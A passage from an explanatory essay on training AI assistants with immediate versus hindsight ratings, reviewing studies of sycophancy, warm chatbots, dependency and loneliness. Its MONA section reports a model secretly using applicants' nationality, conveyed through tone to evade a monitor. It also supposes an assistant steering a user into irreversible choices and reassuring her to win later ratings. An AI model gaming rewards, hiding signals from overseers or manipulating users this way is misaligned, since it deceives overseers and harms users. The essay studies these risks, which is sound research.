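The researchers also asked a question that resembles a hindsight rating: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. The gap was just as large in the control group, and average answers did not differ between people who had discussed a problem and people who had discussed a hobby, so the gap is not good evidence that the advice worked.

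People who act on advice may be more motivated to change their lives, or may say what they think the researchers want to hear. The wording also favours them, since someone who followed no advice can hardly say that it made her feel better. The company behind the assistant might get similarly flattering answers if it asked only people who had moved to Bristol on its advice. The trial could detect this bias because it had a control group.

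Participants followed the model's advice slightly more often when it had personal details about them (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher than that of people whose advice was not personalised, but still no higher than the control group's. In a later five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) found that repeated use changed how useful an assistant seemed more than personalisation did.

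The trial also gives a weak hint that people like agreement. The model's overall level of sycophancy was not related to whether people followed its advice. In an unplanned analysis of particular forms of sycophancy, however, people followed advice more often if the model had flattered them. Users who invite flattery may also be more willing to take advice.

The results are limited in scope because each participant had one short conversation and most problems were not severe. A second model also removed potentially harmful advice before participants saw it, although only 0.09% of messages needed this. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice.

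The trial measured feelings more thoroughly than the other studies, but it does not establish an affective forecasting error because participants did not predict how following the advice would make them feel. At the end of the conversation, they rated the advice and said whether they intended to follow it. Some may have expected to feel much better and been disappointed. Others may have wanted to fix a problem at work without expecting their mood to change, in which case an unchanged well-being score would be what they expected.

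## How ratings and well-being change over weeks of use

In the UK trial of personal advice, each person had one conversation with the model. People who use an assistant every day may grow tired of it or attached to it, and the habit may affect how they spend the rest of their time. Several research teams have followed regular users for weeks or months to measure these changes.

### Warmth that loses its appeal

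In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people's reactions to a warm, sociable assistant change over a month. They used a steering vector to make five versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. The warm versions, which the researchers call relationship-seeking, made jokes, talked about themselves and claimed to have feelings and life experiences. The cold versions were formal and distant.

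In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version and whether people discussed emotional topics or politics. Another 1,506 adults had one conversation and answered more questions a month later.

After each conversation, people in the main trial rated how engaging and how helpful the model was, from 0 to 100. Once a week, they answered questions about their attachment to it.

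| Measure (0–100) | Average difference, warm minus cold | How the difference changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |

People became a little bored with the warm versions, whose engagingness scores fell by 0.17 points per session. They also came to like the cold versions more, by 0.19 points per session, which accounts for about half of the change.

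Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers use in training "systematically overestimate people's long-term approval" of relationship-seeking behaviour. A developer who relied on the first session would expect an advantage almost three times as large as the one that remained by the twentieth, but would still have picked the version that people found more engaging at the end of the month. If the advantage had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, though it might have levelled off instead.

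These scores all measure people's immediate approval of a new conversation, not how they rate the first one in hindsight. A person might still remember the first conversation as fun after she has tired of the jokes.

The trial is the closest parallel in AI research to the finding that people fail to foresee how much they will get used to marriage or widowhood. However, the researchers did not ask participants in the first week how engaging they expected the model to be in the fourth, and participants may have known that the novelty would wear off.

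Even at first, people preferred moderate warmth, at about half the vector's full strength, to both the cold versions and the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with the vector at 0.28 of full strength.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep checking her phone long after she stops enjoying it. A thumbs-up mostly records liking, while daily use is better evidence of wanting.

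Over the month, people liked the warm versions less but showed more signs of wanting them. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may be a reaction to the study ending rather than steadily growing attachment. People who had used a warm version also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

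To check these answers against behaviour, the researchers let people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. People who had talked to the model only once were about half as likely to do so, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm version than to a cold one.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. In 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. That share alone is weak evidence of dependency, because wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show this pattern by chance if the two changes were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used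 a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern.

The researchers found no detectable improvement in emotional or social health from the warm versions. They calculated a score for each from questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health, with an interval that also included zero.

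People who discussed emotional topics for a month had slightly worse emotional health afterward than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, because the people who had them were doing about as well as people who had only one conversation.

### Feeling better straight afterwards

In the same trial, people rated their mood about 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Other researchers have also found that talking to a chatbot can temporarily lift people's mood.

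In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people discuss three topics with a chatbot for about five minutes each. Another 193 people wrote about each of twelve topics for about a minute. Both groups rated their happiness immediately after each topic. For nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after talking with the chatbot than after writing, and the difference was largest for unpleasant topics such as guilt and depression. Some of that difference may come from the extra time, since someone who has just described a painful memory may need more than a minute to recover.

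Heffner and colleagues partly attribute the improvement to "sentiment prediction errors", meaning people's messages became more positive than expected. But the researchers worked out the expected tone themselves, starting from a neutral tone and then using the tone of each person's first message, without asking anyone to predict how the conversation would feel.

The benefit may not last. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a 2026 experiment in which university students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to a random fellow student, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did.

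### When later ratings stay high

People seem to tire of agreement more slowly than they tired of warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people. They compared a sycophantic assistant, which affirmed users' views and reasoning, with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two studies added a challenging assistant, which questioned users' views.

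In the longest study, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal topics with one of the three assistants every other day for three weeks, or used no AI. People with the sycophantic assistant found it more helpful and felt more understood by it throughout, so a developer who asked again after three weeks would have got the same answer as on the first day. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations.

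Those people were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, though they spent no less time with others. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people who used the neutral assistant. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs replication.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that other people seemed less satisfying compared with an assistant that always understood. People with the neutral assistant felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points for people with the sycophantic assistant. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. But the researchers did not vary the gap separately, so people who were already unhappy with their friends might have judged the AI more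 generously.

Another possible explanation is that the sycophantic assistant took users' side in quarrels and made them think worse of the other person, but in a separate study of 1,099 people, the researchers found no increase in blame after one conversation.

In another study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the assistants and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The imagined conversations never took place, so it's unclear which group forecast the effort more accurately.

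Suppose the woman who moved to Bristol spends her evenings talking to an assistant that agrees with her, and finds her new colleagues a little disappointing by comparison. In September she rates the assistant highly, which accurately reflects how the conversations felt. She blames Bristol for the disappointment. A later rating of the assistant would miss this harm because it affects her friendships. The company would have to ask about her social life separately and compare her answers with those of people who used a different assistant.

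After 500 people had short conversations with all three assistants, which were unlabeled, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to mention objective advice.

Participants felt more understood over time in this study but less so in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. This may be because people tire of an assistant's jokes and invented life story sooner than of its agreement. The studies also used different models, questions and schedules, which could explain the difference instead.

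### Two weeks without AI

Even an assistant that people use for work could affect their social lives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. Some stopped for two weeks, and the control group stopped for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

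| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) |

Giving up AI for two weeks had no significant effect on people's mood or general well-being, either during that time or afterwards. A company that asked users only how they were feeling would probably have missed the change in loneliness.

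Some people described asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI. If an assistant gives someone a good recipe, she is right to approve of it. She would have no reason to change her rating a month later, even though she missed a phone call to her mother that she may never have thought of making.

The effects are small, and several features of the experiment make them uncertain. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80, compared with $5.71 in the control group. Only 74% of the control group completed the survey at the end of the intervention, compared with 86% of the group that abstained for longer. About a fifth of the people in that group who completed the survey had broken the rules at some point, which would tend to make any effect look smaller.

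The lower loneliness at follow-up may also reflect people's current habits rather than a lasting effect of the two weeks, since those who had abstained for longer said they were still using AI less. However, records from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data showed no clear difference in use between the groups.

Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Their willingness could reflect the extra work they expected as well as how they expected to feel, so it isn't an affective forecast.

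### A year with AI companions

Experiments lasting a few weeks can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for years. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged after a year spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

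Only 439 people answered the second survey. Most of the original participants had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot remove bias from differences they did not measure.

The direction of cause is also unclear. The later survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. Chatbot use at the start of the year had no significant direct link with well-being at the end.

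*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 2026 study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, gives better evidence on this point because it surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year. When people felt more emotionally isolated, they later used chatbots more for company, and using chatbots more also predicted feeling more isolated four months later. Chatbot use did not significantly predict changes in a broader measure of social connection. Something else in people's lives could still have caused the changes in both isolation and chatbot use.

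If loneliness leads people to chatbots and chatbots make them lonelier, users could easily misjudge the effect. Someone who feels better after each conversation may credit the chatbot with helping her through a lonely winter, even if it made her slightly lonelier over those months.

### Do people foresee how AI will make them feel?

Few studies have asked people to forecast how using AI will make them feel and then measured how they felt. None of the long trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and Zhao and their colleagues included such forecasts. No published study appears to have tested whether people can predict how giving up AI will feel.

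Some related studies compare expectations with experience but mostly measure things other than feelings. Morabito and colleagues asked people matching questions before and after they used a model, such as whether they would find it useful and whether they had. Yu and colleagues found that people overestimate how much effort a chatbot saves and underestimate how often they will use one. One group predicted they would use it for 33% of a set of simple tasks, but another group, free to choose, used it for 47%. A person could therefore correctly predict how an hour with an AI companion will feel and still be wrong about how many hours she will spend with it.

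The most direct test is in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). Participants predicted how lonely and how connected they would feel after 15 minutes of an activity, did the activity, then answered the same questions about how they felt. The table shows their average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means lonelier.

| Activity | Predicted | Reported afterwards |
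|---|---|---|
| Talking to another person | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Talking to an AI companion | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Watching YouTube | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Doing nothing | 61.2 | 63.7 |

People expected to feel about 9 points lonelier after talking to the AI than they did. They were too pessimistic about the AI, which is the opposite of what the argument against immediate approval would lead one to expect. The Chicago commuters made a similar mistake when they underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to a stranger. The error was almost as large for YouTube as for the AI, so it may have little to do with AI.

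The average forecasts put the four activities in the right order, although each person predicted only one of them. The forecast advantage of talking to a person over talking to the AI was 7.2 points, but the reported advantage was only 1.6. Someone who relied on such forecasts might go to more trouble to find company than the difference after 15 minutes would justify. The study did not measure the benefits of that company a month later.

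The AI group had only 54 people, and the researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing comprehension checks. They report that the results held when they included those people.

De Freitas and colleagues then asked 246 people to imagine talking to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and to predict their loneliness before and after each conversation. Another 314 people had these conversations for seven days. The predicted drop in loneliness averaged 4.4 points per conversation, and the actual drop averaged 5.9. The researchers found no significant difference between the two in their planned analysis. A simpler test showed a significant difference, but it treated each person's seven days as if they came from seven different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

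This second study also comes closest to testing whether people foresee getting used to an AI companion. The predicted and actual benefits both shrank over the week, at rates that did not differ significantly. The study therefore found no sign that people failed to foresee the change, though a week may be too short for the kind of boredom Kirk and colleagues observed to develop.

Pessimism about AI could affect whom people turn to for support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and predict how supportive an AI and a human stranger would be. People then chose which they would rather talk to, but the researchers assigned their partner at random. After five minutes of messaging, 529 people who had talked to an AI rated it as much more supportive than they had expected. People who had chosen a human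 and got one received less support than they had expected.

Because the researchers ignored people's choices when assigning partners, they could check whether those choices were good. People who had chosen the AI enjoyed the conversation more if they got the AI. People who had chosen a human were somewhat less satisfied with a human than with the AI, and enjoyed the conversation no more. Their choice brought them no immediate benefit, which is better evidence than a forecasting error alone. But the human was an untrained stranger, so the result does not apply to choosing between an AI and a friend. People may also prefer a human for reasons other than how a five-minute conversation will feel.

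Whether people had talked to an AI or a human affected which they preferred for future conversations. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people told to discuss personal topics but hardly changed among those told to discuss other things.

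These people may have learned that AI was better at listening than they had thought, in which case their later preference is better informed. Or a month of personal conversations may have made them want more of them, as in the trial of warm and cold assistants. A user's rating at the end of the month would reflect the change in preference in either case, so it couldn't be used to tell the two apart.

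## What a later rating corrects, what it misses and what could replace it

By September, the woman in Bristol has lived there for five months and no longer has to predict how those months will feel. Her rating of the assistant's advice can still be wrong, because a survey about the move makes her focus on it and her mood that day may affect her answers. How much the delay helps depends on which error affected her first rating.

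| Error in the immediate rating | Effect of rating later | What can limit or undo the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Impact bias | Removes it for the months she has lived through | A question about the move itself; the years still to come |
| Focusing illusion | Reduces it, because daily life draws attention to other things | Wording that mentions one feature |
| Projection bias | Removes the influence of her mood when she asked for advice | Her mood when she rates, or when she first tried the option |
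| Factual error | Removes it if she learns the truth | False beliefs she never discovers |

### Impact bias and the focusing illusion

If she were asked about her mood in general, her answer would contain no forecast of those five months, but a question about the move would make her focus on it again. The Happier Lives Institute warns of the same problem in evaluations of programmes meant to improve people's lives, because asking people how a programme made them feel can make it look more effective than it was. It advises researchers to ask about overall well-being, several times over a long period.

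It also cites a study in which people overestimated how bad they would feel after a break-up but underestimated how bad they would feel about it on Valentine's Day. A survey could act as a reminder, as Valentine's Day did.

Her rating may also include a forecast of the years ahead. If she expects to stay in Bristol for ten years, she has experienced only a small part of what the advice led to. In the German survey, people who had already married or lost a spouse still misjudged how satisfied they would be five years later.

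Reducing the error from the focusing illusion may still leave the wrong option first. The renter choosing between two flats gave the harbour view 70% of the weight during her visit, but it took up only 30% of her attention once she lived there. Suppose a survey mentions the view and raises its weight from 30% to 50%. The error in the harbour flat's lead is now 1.4 points, half the original 2.8, but the harbour flat still scores 6.5 to the quiet flat's 6.0, even though the quiet flat would make her happier. A question that didn't mention the view might avoid this.

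### When a passing state colours a lasting judgement

If the woman asked about resigning just after a row with her manager, she has probably calmed down by September. But she was also in temporary states when she got to know Bristol, and people tend to credit or blame a thing for feelings that their state at the time caused. Economists call this attribution bias.

In *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice*, Haggag, Pope and colleagues (2019) tested this bias with an unfamiliar drink. One group drank half a cup of water and the other drank three cups, and then everyone drank a mixture of milk, orange juice and sugar (Olssen and Rafey, 2020, *Recitation 10*, teaching slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology). The thirstier group liked the mixture better. Later, in a neutral state, they were also more willing to have it again. Haggag and colleagues found a similar effect among thousands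 of amusement park visitors, who were more likely to return if the weather had been pleasant on their last visit.

An index kept by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics labels Haggag and colleagues' article as retracted without giving a reason, but the economics database EconPapers lists it without that label. The article's results therefore need support from other studies.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Lifelong Decisions Based on a Momentary Mood* describes a study by Haggag and others of more than 18,000 students at West Point, the US military academy. The academy decides when first-year students take their compulsory courses, and students usually choose a main subject the following year. Those who had taken a course at 7:30 a.m. were about 10% less likely to choose a related subject. Each class they had attended earlier on the same day as a course lowered the probability by about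 12%. The effects remained after the researchers accounted for grades, so poor grades don't seem to explain them. The students may have blamed the subject for their tiredness.

Olssen and Rafey set out a formula for this bias that closely resembles the one for projection bias:

predicted utility = (1 − m) × utility in the present state + m × utility in the state when she last tried it

Here m is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. Projection bias can reverse the order of two options only if they rank differently in the two states. Attribution bias can reverse the order even if the same option is better in every state, because the woman may have tried each option in a different state. For example, if Bristol always suits her one point better than Leeds, she could still rate Leeds higher because she was exhausted during her first months in Bristol and remembers Leeds from a good year.

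| City | Happiness in a good state | Happiness in a bad state | Happiness in her present, neutral state | State when she lived there | Her judgement if m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | Bad | 4.9 |
| Leeds | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | Good | 5.1 |

She concludes that Leeds was better, and would conclude the same with any m above one-third. Combining many users' ratings would not remove this error if most people are exhausted after they move.

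People can also mistake surprise for a quality of the thing that surprised them. In Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias* (2023), 866 people listened to book reviews and judged whether each was favourable. Some heard an annoying sound over the reviews. One group knew from the start which version they would get, while another flipped a coin to decide. At least eight hours later, everyone said how much more of the task they would do for extra pay. When the stakes were highest, people who had won the quiet version by a coin flip were 20% more willing to work than those who had always expected it. People who had lost the flip were 25% less willing than those who had always expected the noise.

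In a second experiment, 87 people flipped a coin to decide which of the tasks they would do, then repeated it a week later, knowing what to expect. Those with the quiet version became less willing to work, and those with the noisy version became more willing. Repeating the task without the surprise apparently corrected some of the error, but people seldom get to repeat a decision like moving to Bristol.

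This adds to the evidence that an assistant could earn better hindsight ratings by promising less. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) show in a theoretical model that the bias gives people a reason to manage others' expectations. In the same model, people who are especially sensitive to disappointment become too pessimistic about options with variable results. Hindsight ratings might therefore favour safe recommendations over risky ones that are better on average.

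### Facts that come to light

Later ratings correct factual errors best, as the experiments with simulated and real shoppers showed. But those shoppers learned the one fact that mattered. The woman in Bristol will find out what rent she pays, but if the assistant wrongly told her that her old employer was about to cut jobs, she may never check, and her later rating would miss the error. Later ratings from the Claude users who still held false beliefs had the same problem.

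Hindsight ratings have four other known weaknesses. A user may blame good advice for bad luck. She may misremember how she felt before she took the advice. She may have adapted her preferences to the life she ended up with. The people who answer a later survey may also differ from those who don't.

### The case for training on foresight

A more serious objection is that training an assistant on later ratings rewards any behaviour that raises them. If the ratings depend on what happens after the conversation, that includes behaviour that changes the outcome in ways nobody wanted or changes the person who gives the rating.

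In Gilbert and Ebert's experiments with photographs and posters, people liked a choice more when they could not undo it. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings could therefore learn to advise the woman to sell her flat in Leeds before she moves, and to reassure her throughout the summer that she was right. Together, these steps could secure a high rating in September, even if neither would be enough alone.

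Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this kind of behaviour multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The multi-step kind needs at least two actions that work only together, which can make it much harder to detect than a single bad answer.

The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, proposed a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to maximise the discounted sum of present and later rewards. MONA drops all the later rewards and maximises

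reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training is myopic because later rewards have no effect on how the system learns to act now. The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are a good idea. The overseer must not base the approval on what the action led to.

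In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. Another copy of the model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model would therefore score higher if it secretly used nationality.

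With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using applicants' nationality. It never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through tone. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh applicant, a teacher who spent almost everything she earned, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had little money left. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. A model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance.

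The researchers then changed the source of MONA's approval. They gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and scored the decision it made, rather than asking a language model whether the text looked good. The hidden signals returned. This version resembles training on hindsight ratings, where the application corresponds to the advice and the fixed model to the user who acts on it. An assistant might similarly learn to word its advice so that users make choices they will later rate highly, and no reviewer could see from the text why the wording had that effect.

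The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it would. The task had only two steps, and the researchers built in a reward for cheating. They also did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, because they thought developers could still notice and correct reward hacking in them. MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise as good.

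Farquhar and colleagues discuss Liang and colleagues' proposal and accept that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns approval in a single step. They argue that for future systems far more capable than people, it would be safer to keep rating answers in foresight and deal with sycophancy by other means.

The obvious objection is that foresight is subject to every forecasting error. An overseer who approves advice about Bristol has to predict how a stranger will feel there. She may overestimate how much the move will affect the stranger, give the weather too much weight, or forget how tired the stranger will be. The assistant can also influence her prediction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to make a human rater believe its action will turn out well. The shopping adviser earned high ratings for bad advice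 in this way.

Whether hindsight or foresight is better probably depends on how much influence the assistant has after it gives the advice. Someone who buys a television finds out whether it has the promised resolution, and the assistant can do little to change that, so hindsight seems safer. An AI companion that talks to its user every evening has many chances to influence her before she rates it, so the argument for foresight is stronger.

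### Better forecasts

Overseers can use more than imagination to predict how an action will turn out. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that they could use prediction markets or whole research projects, as long as they don't use the outcome of the system's own action. An overseer could therefore look up how people who moved to Bristol without the assistant's advice felt afterwards.

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) found that such reports can be more useful than a description of the event. In their first experiment, female students each predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student, then went on the date. According to Time magazine, before predicting, some saw his photograph and a profile with details such as his age, home town and favourite film. Others saw only how another woman had rated her date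 with him, from 1 to 100.

The 25 women in the analysis predicted their own enjoyment more accurately when they knew only the other woman's rating. (Time reports 33 participants, which may include women who only supplied ratings.) A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation, gave the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the improvement in accuracy at 30 to 60%.

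Gilbert, quoted in National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, argues that people largely agree about what is pleasant, and that neighbours and friends agree even more. Another person's report also reflects everything that happened on the date, including things nobody would think to imagine. Such a report could reduce all three forecasting biases, although the other person may have been in an unusual state too.

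The evidence is limited. The first experiment was small, and it tested whether women could predict their enjoyment of one date, not whether they could choose the better of two men. A five-minute date is much simpler than a move to another city. The women were students at the same university, whereas people who moved to Bristol may differ from the woman in Leeds in age, income and reasons for going. People who hated Bristol may have left, so a survey of current residents would miss them. An assistant could partly correct for this by looking for reports from people who moved there in the same year, wherever they live now.

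Users may not appreciate such advice. Participants in both experiments, and independent judges, wrongly believed that information about the event would lead to better predictions than someone else's reaction. If users believe the same about AI advice, they may give a higher immediate rating to a vivid description of Bristol than to a plain report of how earlier arrivals felt. Training on immediate approval would then discourage the more accurate method.

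Another approach is to ask people to picture an ordinary day before they decide. An assistant could ask the woman in Leeds to describe a wet Tuesday in November, from her journey to work until bedtime. The football diary was a similar exercise, but there is only weak evidence that it made forecasts more accurate. A press release for the speed-dating study, reposted by Science 2.0, describes earlier attempts to improve how people imagine future events as "generally unsuccessful". An ordinary-day prompt takes very little effort, but it should work mainly against focalism. It would not help an angry person imagine being calm, or help people predict how well they will cope with bad news.

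Simulated hindsight works better for facts than for feelings. In one of their shopping experiments, Liang and colleagues varied how much of the simulated outcome the evaluator saw. Partial information reduced the mismatch between satisfaction and true utility, and complete information aligned the two. To help raters predict feelings, the developer could add reports from people who had lived through something similar, which would combine this method with Gilbert's. Farquhar and colleagues would still object, because they consider approval based on simulated outcomes less safe than an overseer's own prediction.

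Stray and colleagues proposed that recommender systems show users a monthly summary and, after time to reflect, ask them for a rating. This approach would suit habits better than single decisions. Because the summary covers a whole month, no single conversation would get all the user's attention. The summary could show her that she had spent 40 hours with an AI companion, a total she might not have noticed. However, developers could not tell from the rating which answers to change, and users could give too much weight to whatever the summary puts first. The rating would also miss harms that the user never connects with the assistant, such as disappointment with her friends.

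### Using a small sample of delayed ratings

A company could keep collecting immediate ratings and use a much smaller number of delayed ones to correct them. It would choose advice conversations at random, contact those users months later, and calculate how far the two ratings differ for each type of request:

corrected average = average immediate rating in all conversations − average of (immediate − delayed) in the sample

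The company has to estimate the correction separately for each kind of answer, because a single correction for each type of request would leave the answers ranked in the same order. It also has to give users one kind or the other at random so that the two groups are comparable. For serious decisions, it should do this only with answers that expert reviewers consider acceptable.

Suppose a company does this for two types of request, with ratings from 1 to 5 (the figures are invented).

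| Request | Kind of answer | Immediate average | Immediate minus delayed, in the sample | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to move for a job | Cheerful | 4.3 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Whether to move for a job | Cautious | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| How to fix a program | Short | 4.4 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| How to fix a program | Long | 4.2 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The correction reverses the order for advice about moving but leaves it unchanged for programming, where the company could go on using immediate ratings.

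Estimating these corrections would not take many replies. If the difference between a user's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, 400 replies for each kind of answer give each correction a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05. The cautious answer's lead of 0.3 points then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14, ignoring the tiny uncertainty in the immediate averages. Good and bad luck would largely average out over 400 people, unless a recession affected everyone who moved that year.

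The immediate ratings are useful only if they correlate with the delayed ones. If both have the same spread, this method is more precise than averaging the delayed ratings only when the correlation is above 0.5. With a weaker correlation, the company should give the immediate ratings less weight.

The company should ask about the user's general mood before the survey mentions the advice, because the order of questions can change the answers. Sending the survey on random days and at random hours would help passing moods average out. The company could also contact some people after a month and others after six months or a year, to see whether the ratings have settled. It should also invite people who have stopped using the assistant, and pay them for their time. The UK trial of personal advice got answers from nearly all its participants, but the follow-up came only two to three weeks later.

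This design only partly addresses the objection from Farquhar and colleagues. If the company corrects averages for broad kinds of answer, an assistant gains less from influencing one user than it would if each delayed rating were a reward. But repeated training could still favour a kind of answer that makes people content by leaving them unable to change their minds. The company should therefore keep some delayed ratings out of training, use them only to check the results, and have reviewers look for advice that closes off options.

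A difference between the two ratings would still not show whether users had misjudged their feelings or the facts. To find out, the company could ask a random half of the sample, at the time of the conversation, what they expected to happen and how happy they expected to be in general. In the later survey, it would ask what had happened and how happy they were. Asking for a forecast might change what people decide, and the company could check for this by comparing the two halves.
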